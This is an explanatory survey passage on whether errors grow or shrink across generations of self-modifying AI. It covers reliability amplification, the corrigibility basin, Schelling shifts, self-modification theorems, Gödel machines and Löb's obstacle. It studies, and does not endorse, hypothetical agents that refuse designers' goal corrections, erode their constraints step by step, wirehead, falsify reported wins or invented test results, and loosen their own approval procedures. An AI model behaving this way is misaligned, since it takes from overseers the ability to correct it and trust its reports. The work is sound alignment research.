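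In his remedy, called reliability amplification, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each agent is bad with probability 1%, two or more are bad only 0.03% of the time, and exactly one is bad 2.9% of the time. Choosing among the three proposals at random in those cases would give a 1% failure rate, the same as a single agent's, so the method helps only if sound agents are better than chance at recognising a bad proposal. If they recognised it half the time, the failure rate would be about 0.5%.

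Whether errors shrink over a full cycle depends on the starting failure rate. Suppose that combining agents multiplies the failure rate by ten, and that voting then works as well as possible. A starting rate of 0.1% rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%, so the next generation is more reliable. A starting rate of 1% rises to 10% and falls only to 2.8%, and another cycle takes it to 19%. In this example, errors shrink if the starting rate is below about one in 300.

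Christiano's version is harder to achieve than von Neumann's because agents may disagree without any of them being wrong. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, a vote gives no protection when the sound agents can't agree on a good answer. For a long task, the agents also need a shared plan, or choosing a first step may commit them all to one agent's plan. Their abilities must be roughly equal too, since one very capable bad agent could mislead two weaker sound ones. Discussion also leaves less time for the task, so making the group more reliable makes it somewhat less capable. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that a full cycle could improve both reliability and capability. An objection published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was that solving one difficulty seemed to make others worse, and that no single setting of the scheme appeared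 to solve them all.

Abstaining is sometimes safer than choosing an answer. A talk on *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a method that combines the outputs of several models and abstains when they have nothing in common. Its guarantees require a majority of the models to be sound. Abstention would suit an evaluator because the worst immediate result of rejecting a change is that the current generation stays in place.

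All these methods fail when the voters share a fault. Three copies of a program with the same bug will agree on the wrong answer. Suppose each voter fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that affects all the voters at once. A majority vote of three is then wrong about 0.12% of the time, and even a thousand voters could not get below 0.1%. For the same average risk, shared causes made a single chain of changes safer, but they remove most of the benefit of redundancy.

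Descendants of one seed are especially likely to share faults. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine all used the same language model, so a vote among them might have accepted the test results that the model invented. Different safety methods can also share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether common alignment techniques fail independently or in the same circumstances, since several layers of protection help much less if one situation defeats them all.

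### The corrigibility basin

Redundancy needs several agents, but Christiano also argues that a single corrigible agent would correct its own remaining faults. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he uses the term broadly to describe an agent that helps people find and fix mistakes in it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

He reasons that most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences. If an agent has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, its successors will probably inherit the distortion and may add to it, so $a$ in the recursion is 1 or more. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Each generation should therefore remove some of the distortion, which makes $a$ less than 1.

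Christiano calls the range of starting points from which small errors would die out a "broad basin of attraction". He compares a series of systems that starts inside it to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, who drifts back to the middle after a small misstep, rather than on a balance beam. Designers would have to make the first system close enough to corrigible, but they wouldn't have to specify human values exactly.

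Much depends on why the agent accepts correction. If it does so only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in those values could turn it against the overseer. Christiano prefers an agent that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference for a working off switch. He argues that an agent doesn't need an accurate model of a person to predict that they would object to being deceived.

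Christiano presents the argument as informal and concedes that some small changes could still push an agent out of the basin of corrigibility, and that a learned disposition to accept correction could fail in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky worried that an agent that seemed corrigible when it was less intelligent might behave very differently when it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle of corrigibility. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons and wouldn't be a separate principle for it to reconsider.

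*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that developers can fix the faults they observe but will probably run out of visible faults before they reach the most important ones. The essay compares AI development to building a ship that can be tested only on a lake but must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks, but the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake to prepare for the storm. Similarly, an AI system that has redesigned itself and thought hard about its own motives is very different from the one its developers first tested.

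The agent's willingness to help may not solve this, because the agent also has to guess how its motives will change. Training can also make a bad behaviour disappear in tests without removing its cause. On this account, $a$ is below 1 for visible errors but not for hidden ones. The essay concludes that this path is almost certain to fail, but it bases that estimate on imagining faults that tests would miss, which it admits can exaggerate the danger. It also says that better tools for inspecting a system would improve the odds somewhat.

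### Schelling shifts

A lineage can move far from its original standards even if every generation makes only changes it considers safe. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* describes an agent that weakens one of its constraints to gain performance and stops at 95% of the original strength, which it is sure is safe. Its successor judges safety from this new position and allows another 5% cut, leaving 90.25%, which the first agent would not have accepted. A Schelling shift occurs when an agent fails to foresee that changing something will make its next version more willing to change it further. The name comes from the Schelling point, which here means a natural place for the agent to stop.

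If the cuts continue at the same rate, less than half of the constraint remains after 14 changes. Let $e_t$ be the fraction of the original constraint that has gone. Then

$$e_{t+1} = 0.95\,e_t + 0.05,$$

which has $a$ below 1 but settles at $0.05/(1-0.95) = 1$, a complete loss. A value of $a$ below 1 is therefore no comfort unless $b/(1-a)$ is also small enough to tolerate.

Constant cuts of 5% understate the problem the essay describes, because they assume that one cut doesn't lead the next version to make a larger one. If each cut were instead half as large again as the one before (5%, 7.5%, 11.25% and so on), the constraint would fall below half its original strength after five changes.

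If designers can identify and measure a constraint, the obvious remedy is to set a floor at 95% of the seed's value and store it where later generations can't edit it. That wouldn't cover everything because, as the essay points out, the quantity that shifts may not correspond to any human concept, and the consequences may not appear until many generations later. Forbidding cuts in two consecutive generations would not help, since the second cut could come ten generations after the first.

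One reader replied that almost any AI would want to keep its values from drifting, so designers could leave much of the problem to the system. He made an exception for a seed that starts well below human intelligence and improves itself, because it may not understand what its changes will do. This is an argument against very simple seeds, at least if they can edit their own values. Another reader objected that some drift is improvement, as when an agent revises one value to make it consistent with others.

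The agent in Christiano's argument tries to match the preferences of an overseer outside it, while the agent in the Schelling argument judges each change by its own current standard, which shifts as the agent changes. The first case can turn into the second if the overseer also judges each change against the previous version. For example, a person who approved a 5% cut yesterday may see another 5% cut as equally minor today.

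### Measuring $a$

Researchers could estimate $a$ by running two copies of the same lineage, planting a known error in one, and measuring the gap between them in each later generation. Both copies pick up new errors at the same average rate, so $b$ cancels out, and the average gap $d_t$ follows

$$d_{t+1} = a\,d_t.$$

They would need many pairs, because individual changes depend partly on chance, and the lineages would have to be long. After five generations, a planted error has 90% of its original size if $a$ is 0.98 and 110% if $a$ is 1.02. Noise in the scores could easily hide that difference. After 50 generations, the figures are 36% and 269%.

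Researchers could test for a basin by planting errors of different sizes. If Christiano is right, small errors should shrink, though large ones might grow, and the experiment could find the size that separates them. To test for Schelling shifts, researchers could slightly weaken a constraint in one copy of a system and see whether its descendants weaken it further than the descendants of an unaltered copy do. They would also need to plant some errors that the evaluator can detect and others that it can't, since critics of the basin idea expect only the detectable ones to shrink.

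A value of $a$ measured in weak systems might not hold for stronger ones. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement as the systems became more capable, using an outside test that the systems could neither influence nor recognise.

Little of this work exists. Max Harms developed a version of Christiano's idea in which corrigibility is an agent's only goal. Like Christiano, he expects nearly corrigible systems to help people make them more corrigible. According to a podcast summary by Wilbin, Harms says that essentially nobody has followed up his theory with benchmarks or training runs.

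## What do models of self-modifying agents show?

An agent that can rewrite its own program could also rewrite its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when that option does harm. It describes an agent by its policy, a rule that maps all the agent's past actions and observations to its next action. One part of each action affects the world, and the other chooses the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step.

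A utility function gives each situation a score between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximize the total. A score $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later scores count for less. The highest possible total is therefore $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if $\gamma = 0.9$.

The model lets the agent make any change to itself at any step, which deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a policy depends on the whole history. An agent can therefore behave differently as it learns while still following the same policy.

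### Three ways to judge a change

Suppose a robot chooses each day between baking and resting. Its utility function scores baking at 0.8 and resting at 0. On the first day, the robot can also replace this function with one that scores every situation at 1. It would then have no reason to bake, so we assume it rests from the second day on. It bakes on the first day either way, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

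Whether the robot makes the change depends on how it calculates the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future day with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and takes into account what its changed self would actually do.

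| Agent | Expected total if it keeps its function | Expected total if it replaces it | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Keep |

By the original function, the replacement brings a total of only 0.8, whichever kind of robot makes it.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a function that always gives the top score is an optimal plan. An ignorant agent sees no difference between changing and not changing, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses the best available action by the original utility function. This holds because, at each step, a successor that would do worse after some possible observation has a lower expected total, so an optimal agent doesn't choose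 it. They conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its changes and judges them by its current utility function.

This doesn't rule out useful changes. The robot could adopt a faster program that bakes just as well, and its designers don't need to build in a penalty for self-modification.

The theorem has limits even for a perfect agent. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that would let it set its own utility to 1. A realistic version would leave its utility function alone, because its changed self would no longer try to win. But it might still make the chess software report wins that never happened. The theorem doesn't apply to that kind of tampering, because it changes what the agent observes and not its utility function. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival,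 and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility with an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent control its own inputs. They found that the box undermined agents that sought reward, a goal or accurate predictions, but that an agent seeking knowledge behaved as intended.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each change would do. A real system would have to work this out from its successor's program. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) discusses a later framework by Orseau and Ring in which an agent treats its future versions as part of its environment. The agent therefore has to predict their behaviour and can't assume that they will choose well.

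### Why a wrong goal survives

Everitt and colleagues wanted to make precise an argument from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless designers counteract them. One is to preserve the system's goal, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system also pursue it. He expected almost all systems to protect their utility functions. The theorem narrows this claim by showing that the tendency depends on how an agent evaluates the future, and that the hedonistic and ignorant robots don't have it.

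Preserving a goal is good only if the goal is right. Suppose the robot's utility function gives 0.8 a day for normal baking and 0.6 for cautious baking, which wastes less bread. By the baker's standards, the scores should have been 0.3 and 0.9. The designers notice and offer the robot a corrected function, which would make it bake cautiously. A realistic robot judges the offer by its current function, so over ten days it values refusing at 8 and accepting at 6. It refuses, and it would give up anything worth less than 2 to stop the designers from making the change themselves. By the baker's standards, refusing yields a total of 3 instead of 9.

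The robot may have every fact right, including exactly how unhappy the baker will be, but the baker's unhappiness doesn't affect its score. An ignorant robot would see no difference between the two functions and might accept the correction. Greater competence therefore makes this kind of misspecification last longer. This suggests that designers should look for mistakes in a seed's goal before the system can foresee how a correction would affect it.

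Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention two related ones. If designers plan to teach an agent values by gradually replacing its utility function, a realistic agent has a reason to stop the lessons. The designers could instead use one fixed function that scores outcomes by what people turn out to want, so lessons would change the agent's estimates without changing its goal. But they would have to get that function right in the seed.

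The other problem is exploration. An agent sometimes has to try an action that looks worse in order to find out whether it is. Exploring usually lowers the expected score, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. If it has a false belief when it stops, it might never collect the evidence to correct that belief.

### The Simpleton Gambit

A realistic agent will also make itself worse if the reward is large enough. In 2011, Orseau and Ring proposed the Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment in which the environment offers an agent a reward larger than any it could otherwise get, on the condition that it turns itself into a program that can only repeat some default action. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent that maximises utility accepts the offer.

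Suppose the baking robot could get a score of 1 every day, forever, by becoming a simpleton. That is worth 10, compared with 8 for baking. If the robot really would get that score, becoming a simpleton is the correct choice by its own utility function, even though it would lose every ability it had.

This doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the environment responds only to what an agent does, not to how it has changed itself. The gambit breaks that assumption because the reward depends on which program the agent becomes. The same can happen outside thought experiments. An agent might gain by making itself unable to give in to blackmail if potential blackmailers can see the change and give up.

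The danger is accepting a false offer. If the robot believes that the offer is 90% likely to be genuine, and that a simpleton would otherwise score nothing, it expects to score 9 by accepting, so it accepts. If the true probability is only 50%, the expected score was 5. An agent can correct most mistakes once it learns better, but not this one, because a simpleton can't learn or act on new information.

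A poorly designed evaluator can similarly reward a change that stops a lineage of agents from improving. If it scores only speed, deleting the code that proposes improvements may raise an agent's score and end all further improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine guarded against this by discarding any agent that could no longer edit code.

### Agents that make small mistakes

No real agent chooses perfectly or knows everything. One might hope that an agent close to perfect would lose very little by modifying itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, tested this by adding four imperfections to the model in which agents change their policies:

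- Suboptimal choice: the agent's expected total is up to $\epsilon$ below the best possible.
- Wrong values: the utility function is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ in any situation.
- Wrong beliefs: the probability that the agent gives to any set of possible next observations is wrong by up to $\epsilon$.
- Wrong discounting: the agent's discount factor $\gamma$ is smaller than the correct one, $\gamma^*$, so it is too impatient.

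The agents with wrong values, beliefs or discounting still optimise perfectly according to them. Tětek and colleagues measure the future value an agent stands to lose from step $t$ onwards, counting step $t$ as the present. For suboptimal choice, the expected loss caused by self-modification is at most

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Because of discounting, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The agent's expected loss at step 1 is at most $\epsilon$, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \epsilon$, and dividing by $\gamma^{t-1}$ gives the first expression. The second expression is the highest total that any agent could lose.

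The table shows the worst-case limits when the correct discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible total is 100. The agents in the first three rows also use 0.99.

| Imperfection | Size of the error | Limit at step 1 | Step 301 | Step 501 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suboptimal choice | total up to 1 below the best | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong values | up to 0.01 in each situation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | up to 0.01 in each probability | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
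| Wrong discounting | 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

The limits in the last three rows stay the same because those agents optimise perfectly. By Everitt and colleagues' theorem, each successor of such an agent does equally well by the same faulty standard, so the gap between that standard and the correct one doesn't widen. This corresponds to $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ in the linear recursion for errors. When an agent chooses suboptimally, the limit grows as if $a$ were $1/\gamma$, about 1.01 here.

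### A loss that doesn't grow can still be large

Tětek and colleagues suggest that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents with imperfect knowledge than for agents that choose imperfectly. This is right about how losses grow, but the table shows that a small error in belief or discounting may already lose an agent nearly all the available value at the first step.

In their worst case for beliefs, an agent scores 1 each day until a disaster happens, and 0 afterwards. One of its two actions is perfectly safe, and the other has a 2% chance of disaster each day. The agent believes that both have a 1% chance, so each estimate is off by only one percentage point. It therefore sees no reason to prefer the safe action and may take the risky one every day. The risk is small on any one day, but repeating it loses about two thirds of the possible total score.

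A wrong discount factor can do just as much harm. Suppose one plan scores 1 a day for the first week and nothing afterwards, and another scores nothing for the first week and 1 a day forever after. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first plan is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent chooses the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

The low limit for wrong values is no more comforting, because it assumes that the utility function is nearly right in every situation. With an error of $\epsilon$, the limit is

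$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

since the agent may score one action too high by $\epsilon$ and a better one too low by $\epsilon$, every day. Yudkowsky's example of a goal that omits consciousness doesn't fit this assumption. Such a goal might match human values closely in ordinary life and be almost completely wrong about a world with nobody in it. The error would then be close to 1 in some situations, and the limit would rule out nothing. A powerful agent could also bring about the very situations where its goal is most wrong.

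### What does the exponential growth depend on?

In the worst case for suboptimal choice, a robot does its job perfectly for 459 days and then never works again. With a discount factor of 0.99, all the work after day 459 is worth just under 1 out of a total of 100 when valued on the first day, so the plan counts as nearly optimal. Valued on day 301, the plan loses 20 out of 100, and on day 460 it loses all 100.

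This robot makes no mistakes for more than a year. The loss grows only because the date on which it stops is getting closer, not because its behaviour gets gradually worse. The formula shows how much future harm an impatient agent could overlook, but it doesn't describe errors building up as each generation adds a little to what it inherited.

The robot also wouldn't need to modify itself to do this. Policies in the model can depend on the whole history, so one unchanging program could count the days and stop after 459. Tětek and colleagues claim that self-modifying agents can lose exponentially more than similar agents that can't modify themselves. This holds only if the unchanging agent is required to be nearly optimal in every situation and the self-modifying agent only at the start.

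It makes some sense to treat fixed programs and self-modifying seeds differently, because designers can examine a fixed program and establish that it works well in general, while a seed may replace the program they examined with one they have never seen. The natural remedy is to hold every generation to the standard that the seed had to meet. If each new policy's loss relative to the best policy must be at most $\epsilon$ when it takes over, counting that moment as the present, the robot that stops after 459 days fails the test long before it stops.

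The loss also depends on how much the designers and the agent discount the future. If designers discount it as steeply as the agent does, they lose no more than $\epsilon$ by their own reckoning. They can lose more if they care about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor only to keep its calculations manageable. With a fixed end date and no discounting, a loss on any later day would count in full on the first day, so the limit would stay at $\epsilon$. But a more patient agent can lose more from wrong beliefs. For a belief error of 0.01, the limit on this loss is 99.5% of the possible total when $\gamma$ is 0.99, and about 17% when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

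The limit for suboptimal choice also applies to an average over what the agent might observe. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and the robot has a 1% chance of seeing a rare signal on the first day. If it adopts a program that stops working permanently if the signal appeared and works normally otherwise, its expected loss is 0.09, which is within the limit. But in the 1% of cases where the signal appears, the robot loses everything from the second day on.

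Tětek and colleagues state most of their assumptions openly. They consider only worst cases, because they want to know what anyone could guarantee, and they say their results don't imply that every such agent will perform this badly. They also leave out people who could correct the agent. Someone checking the robot on day 460 would see that it had stopped and could restore an earlier version, though no earlier test of its work would have revealed the plan.

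### When improvement undermines learning

Agents in these models either have fixed beliefs or learn by a fixed method. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider agents that change their learning method. They divide such an agent into five parts it might modify: its learning algorithm, the set of rules it can represent, its architecture, the machinery it runs on, and the procedure that approves changes. The agent makes a change when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, which it calculates from limited evidence. Such a change can damage its ability to learn from later evidence, a conflict that Wang and colleagues call the utility-learning tension.

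The damage comes from too much flexibility. Suppose the bakery wants to use the temperature to predict whether a day will be busy or quiet. The program fits a polynomial, a curve that can cross zero at most as many times as its degree, and predicts a busy day wherever the curve is positive. With degree 1, the prediction can switch between busy and quiet at most once as the temperature rises, while degree 9 allows up to nine switches, enough to match any pattern of busy and quiet over ten days with different temperatures.

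If temperature has nothing to do with sales, a program that keeps raising the degree of its polynomial will still get all ten past days right, but it will predict new ones no better than a coin toss.

Statisticians measure this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases for which a set of rules can reproduce every possible pattern of answers. For polynomials of degree $d$ in one variable, it is $d+1$. If the VC dimension is finite, a known number of examples is enough for a learner to come close to the best rule in the set with high probability, whatever process generates the cases. If it is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every process.

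A self-modifying agent can keep changing its set of rules. Wang and colleagues therefore combine all the rules that the agent could reach by following its own procedure for accepting changes. They prove that the guarantee holds if and only if this combined set has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. A version that can represent only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but a long enough series of such versions could together include every possible rule.

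Wang and colleagues prove that certain agents will cross this boundary, but these agents get extra utility just for becoming more flexible and can always find a change that makes them so. Few designers would reward flexibility directly. Without that reward, the bakery program would gain nothing by going beyond degree 9, which already fits its ten days perfectly. The degree would start to rise again when new days arrived that the curve didn't fit. Wang and colleagues' broader point is that a rule that rewards fit doesn't guarantee that the growth will stop.

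Crossing the boundary doesn't mean that learning will fail, either. The guarantee covers even the worst possible process, and large neural networks often learn well without one. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that repeated self-modification makes it risky to rely on.

### Two gates

Their remedy is to accept a change only if it passes two tests. The new version must stay within a set of rules that designers fixed beforehand, with a VC dimension of at most $K$. It must also reduce the error on a separate set of validation examples by at least

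$$2\varepsilon_V + \tau, \qquad \text{where } \varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of validation examples, $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails, and $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The term $\varepsilon_V$ allows for luck in the validation scores. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least $\tau$. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the set has an error of 10%, and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 changes.

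The formula gives a reason for staying simple, because the more flexible a system may become, the harder it is to tell a real improvement from a lucky one. With 10,000 validation examples and a 5% chance of failure, and treating the approximation as exact, the improvement must exceed $\tau$ by about 7 percentage points when $K = 10$, 20 points when $K = 100$, and 63 points when $K = 1{,}000$.

These gates would not have prevented the original bakery program's failure. Doubling $s$ never moved the program outside a small set of forecasting rules, and it failed because its log covered four unusual days. Wang and colleagues assume that the validation examples come from the same process as the cases the system will handle later.

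The approval procedure also has to be protected, because an agent that can edit it may gain utility by loosening it. Wang and colleagues suggest enforcing the procedure from outside, requiring every change to it to preserve the same limit, or making it unchangeable, as AERA's designers did with that system's motivations. They don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the safeguards themselves.

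### Starting simple or staying simple?

Wang and colleagues' theorem applies to everything a system could become, so starting simple isn't enough. The guarantee holds for a seed that starts at degree 50 and can never exceed it, but not for one that starts at degree 1 and can keep raising its degree forever. A small seed still has an advantage, because designers can raise the limit as evidence accumulates, so the system can grow without becoming more flexible than its data can support. A seed that starts above the limit fails the test before making any changes.

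Even a seed short enough for people to check line by line may be a very flexible learner, and so not simple in this sense. For example, a rule that predicts a busy day whenever the sine of $cx$ is positive, where $x$ is the temperature, takes one line of code and has one adjustable number, $c$. Yet its VC dimension is infinite, because increasing $c$ makes the wave oscillate faster, without limit. A long seed may be quite rigid, since 49,500 lines of ready-made skills that never change may add no flexibility at all.

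Limiting a program's length also limits its flexibility if the limit applies to every later version. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of at most $n$ bits. Reproducing every pattern of answers on $k$ cases takes $2^k$ different rules, so the VC dimension of such programs can't exceed $n$, provided each program represents one fixed rule. A ceiling of 10 kilobytes gives a VC dimension of at most 80,000. This guarantee is weak, because coming within ten percentage points of the best program's accuracy could take around eight million examples by the same kind of formula. Designers who want a useful guarantee from fewer examples would need a much tighter limit on flexibility than the one program size provides.

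Too much flexibility can also make human corrections less effective. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that a system has to learn from human feedback and similar safety measures, so they work only if it can generalise from them. A very flexible learner can obey ten corrections exactly and behave as before in every other case. Unlike the realistic robot, which would resist having its goal corrected, this learner might accept every correction and still not learn what the people correcting it meant.

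## Can a system prove that its successor is no worse?

Wang and colleagues' two gates depend on test results, and a good result can be due to luck. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which has a stricter evaluator. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

### How a Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, divides the seed into two parts. One is a problem solver that deals with the outside world, and it can be any existing learning algorithm, however poor. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the whole program, including itself. It reasons from axioms that the designers supply:

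- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Program axioms describe the seed's own code.
- Environment axioms contain whatever the designers know about how the world responds, which may include probabilities.
- Utility axioms define what the machine should maximise, typically the expected sum of its rewards over the rest of its life. They also take account of the time it spends computing.

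The machine then repeats these steps:

1. The proof searcher runs short programs that write proofs. Only six instructions can alter a proof, and none of them can insert a false step.
2. These programs also write a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.
3. The searcher looks for a proof of one target theorem, that running *switchprog* now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
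4. When it finds a proof, the machine runs *switchprog*, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that every rewrite the machine makes this way is "globally optimal", because the value of leaving the program alone already includes the value of anything the machine might find by searching longer. The theorem requires that the utility function can be written formally and that the axioms don't contradict one another.

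Suppose a rewrite would raise the bakery's lifetime profit to $105,000 but delete the proof searcher. If the machine kept searching, it would have a 50% chance of finding a rewrite that raises the profit to $130,000. Otherwise it would adopt the first rewrite late, for a profit of $104,000. The expected profit from waiting is therefore $117,000, so the target theorem is false and the machine waits.

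The Gödel machine's changes to itself are "globally optimal" only in the sense that switching now beats waiting, given its axioms and the way it searches. The machine may never find the best program, and it ignores any improvement that it can't prove. Some improvements will always be unprovable, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt improvements without proof, and every gain in the Darwin Gödel Machine came from testing.

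Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the practical difficulty is obtaining a good enough model and proof for changes to a complex learning system. Zhang and colleagues note in their paper on introspection that practical systems have given up the Gödel machine's guarantee and use statistical approximations instead.

### What a false axiom does

The theorem requires consistent axioms, but consistent axioms can be false. Suppose a loaf costs $2 to bake and sells for $3, and customers want either 100 or 140 loaves a day with equal probability. The designers include an axiom that unsold loaves sell the next day at full price, when in fact nobody buys them.

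The current program bakes 100 loaves and earns $100 a day. The proof searcher evaluates a rewrite that always has 140 loaves ready. The rewrite would sell 120 a day on average, and the axiom implies that the 20 leftover loaves would save $40 in baking costs the next day.

| Program | Daily profit according to the axioms | Real daily profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bake 100 | $100 | $100 |
| Have 140 ready | $120 | $80 |

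Using only valid steps, the machine proves that the rewrite will gain the bakery $20 a day. It adopts the rewrite, and the bakery loses $20 a day instead.

A later rewrite could make the mistake harder to find. If day-old bread is as good as fresh, as the axiom states, then recording each loaf's age wastes computing time. The machine can therefore prove that deleting this record is an improvement, and later versions will lack the data that would show the mistake.

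Evidence against an axiom can also make the machine's proofs less reliable. If the machine has an axiom that old loaves are certain to sell, and it records that they didn't, it has a contradiction. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the machine could prove that any rewrite is useful. Designers can avoid this by replacing the certainty with a probability that the machine revises as sales come in.

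No sales record can contradict a utility axiom, because the axiom defines success. A longer version of Schmidhuber's paper, *Goedel Machines*, explains that the machine can rewrite its utility function only if the rewrite is useful according to the current one. This stops the machine from adopting a bogus function with huge rewards, but it also makes the machine behave like the realistic robot, which refused the baker's correction. A misspecified goal therefore passes from one generation to the next, even though the machine proves that each rewrite is useful by that goal.

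*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that logical certainty is an illusion here, because an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed probabilities and so are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is true of proofs about bread sales, but it is less of a problem for changes whose effects stay inside the machine, where proof is most useful. For example, a proof that a faster sorting routine returns the same list as the old one depends mainly on how the hardware works, which engineers understand much better than they understand customers.

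A Gödel machine can therefore start with a very crude problem solver, because it can replace the solver later, but its axioms have to be right from the start.

### Löb's theorem

Even with true axioms, a machine that relies on proof has trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that if a proof system trusts itself about a statement $\varphi$, it can immediately prove $\varphi$. Trusting itself here means proving that if the system can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true.

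That sounds like a harmless thing for a system to believe. To see why it isn't, let $T$ be a proof system that trusts itself about $\varphi$, and let $L$ be the sentence "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$". Such a sentence can refer to itself in much the same way that a program can print its own text. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose $T$ proves $L$. $T$ can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves $L$. Combining this with $L$ gives a proof of $\varphi$.
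2. $T$ can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself. It therefore proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$".
3. Because $T$ trusts itself about $\varphi$, it can shorten this to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$". But that sentence is $L$, so $T$ has now proved $L$.
4. By step 1, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

The argument holds whether or not $\varphi$ is true. If $T$ proved "if $T$ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system $T$ can therefore prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" only when it can already prove $\varphi$.

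### Why this blocks a successor

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in $T$ that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't list the successor's future actions, because working them out in advance would make the successor pointless. The agent therefore has to be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict, a requirement that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle in their 2013 paper on tiling agents.

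The agent therefore needs a general argument. The successor will take an action only if $T$ proves the action safe, so the agent has to show that whatever $T$ proves safe really is safe. But the agent would have to prove this in $T$ itself, and by Löb's theorem $T$ would then prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones. So if $T$ is sound, the agent can't complete the argument, even for an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

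A Gödel machine seems to face the same obstacle when it evaluates a faster proof searcher. Finding proofs sooner is useful only if the rewrites they support are improvements, so the machine would have to prove that a rewrite is an improvement whenever its own axioms imply that it is.

An agent can, however, trust a weaker proof system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ with one more assumption, that everything $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_3$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_2$:

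$$T_3 \to T_2 \to T_1 \to T_0.$$

The last agent can still do ordinary mathematics, but it can't approve another successor in this way. A lineage that needs a billion rewrites would have to start with $T_{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, and each generation could prove slightly less than its parent.

It doesn't help to start with $T_\omega$, which contains all the assumptions in $T_0$, $T_1$, $T_2$ and so on. An agent that uses $T_\omega$ can approve a successor that uses any $T_n$, but it has to choose a specific $n$, and that number then falls with each later successor.

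### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed two ways to avoid the countdown. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), these allow an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's power to prove theorems falls below a set level.

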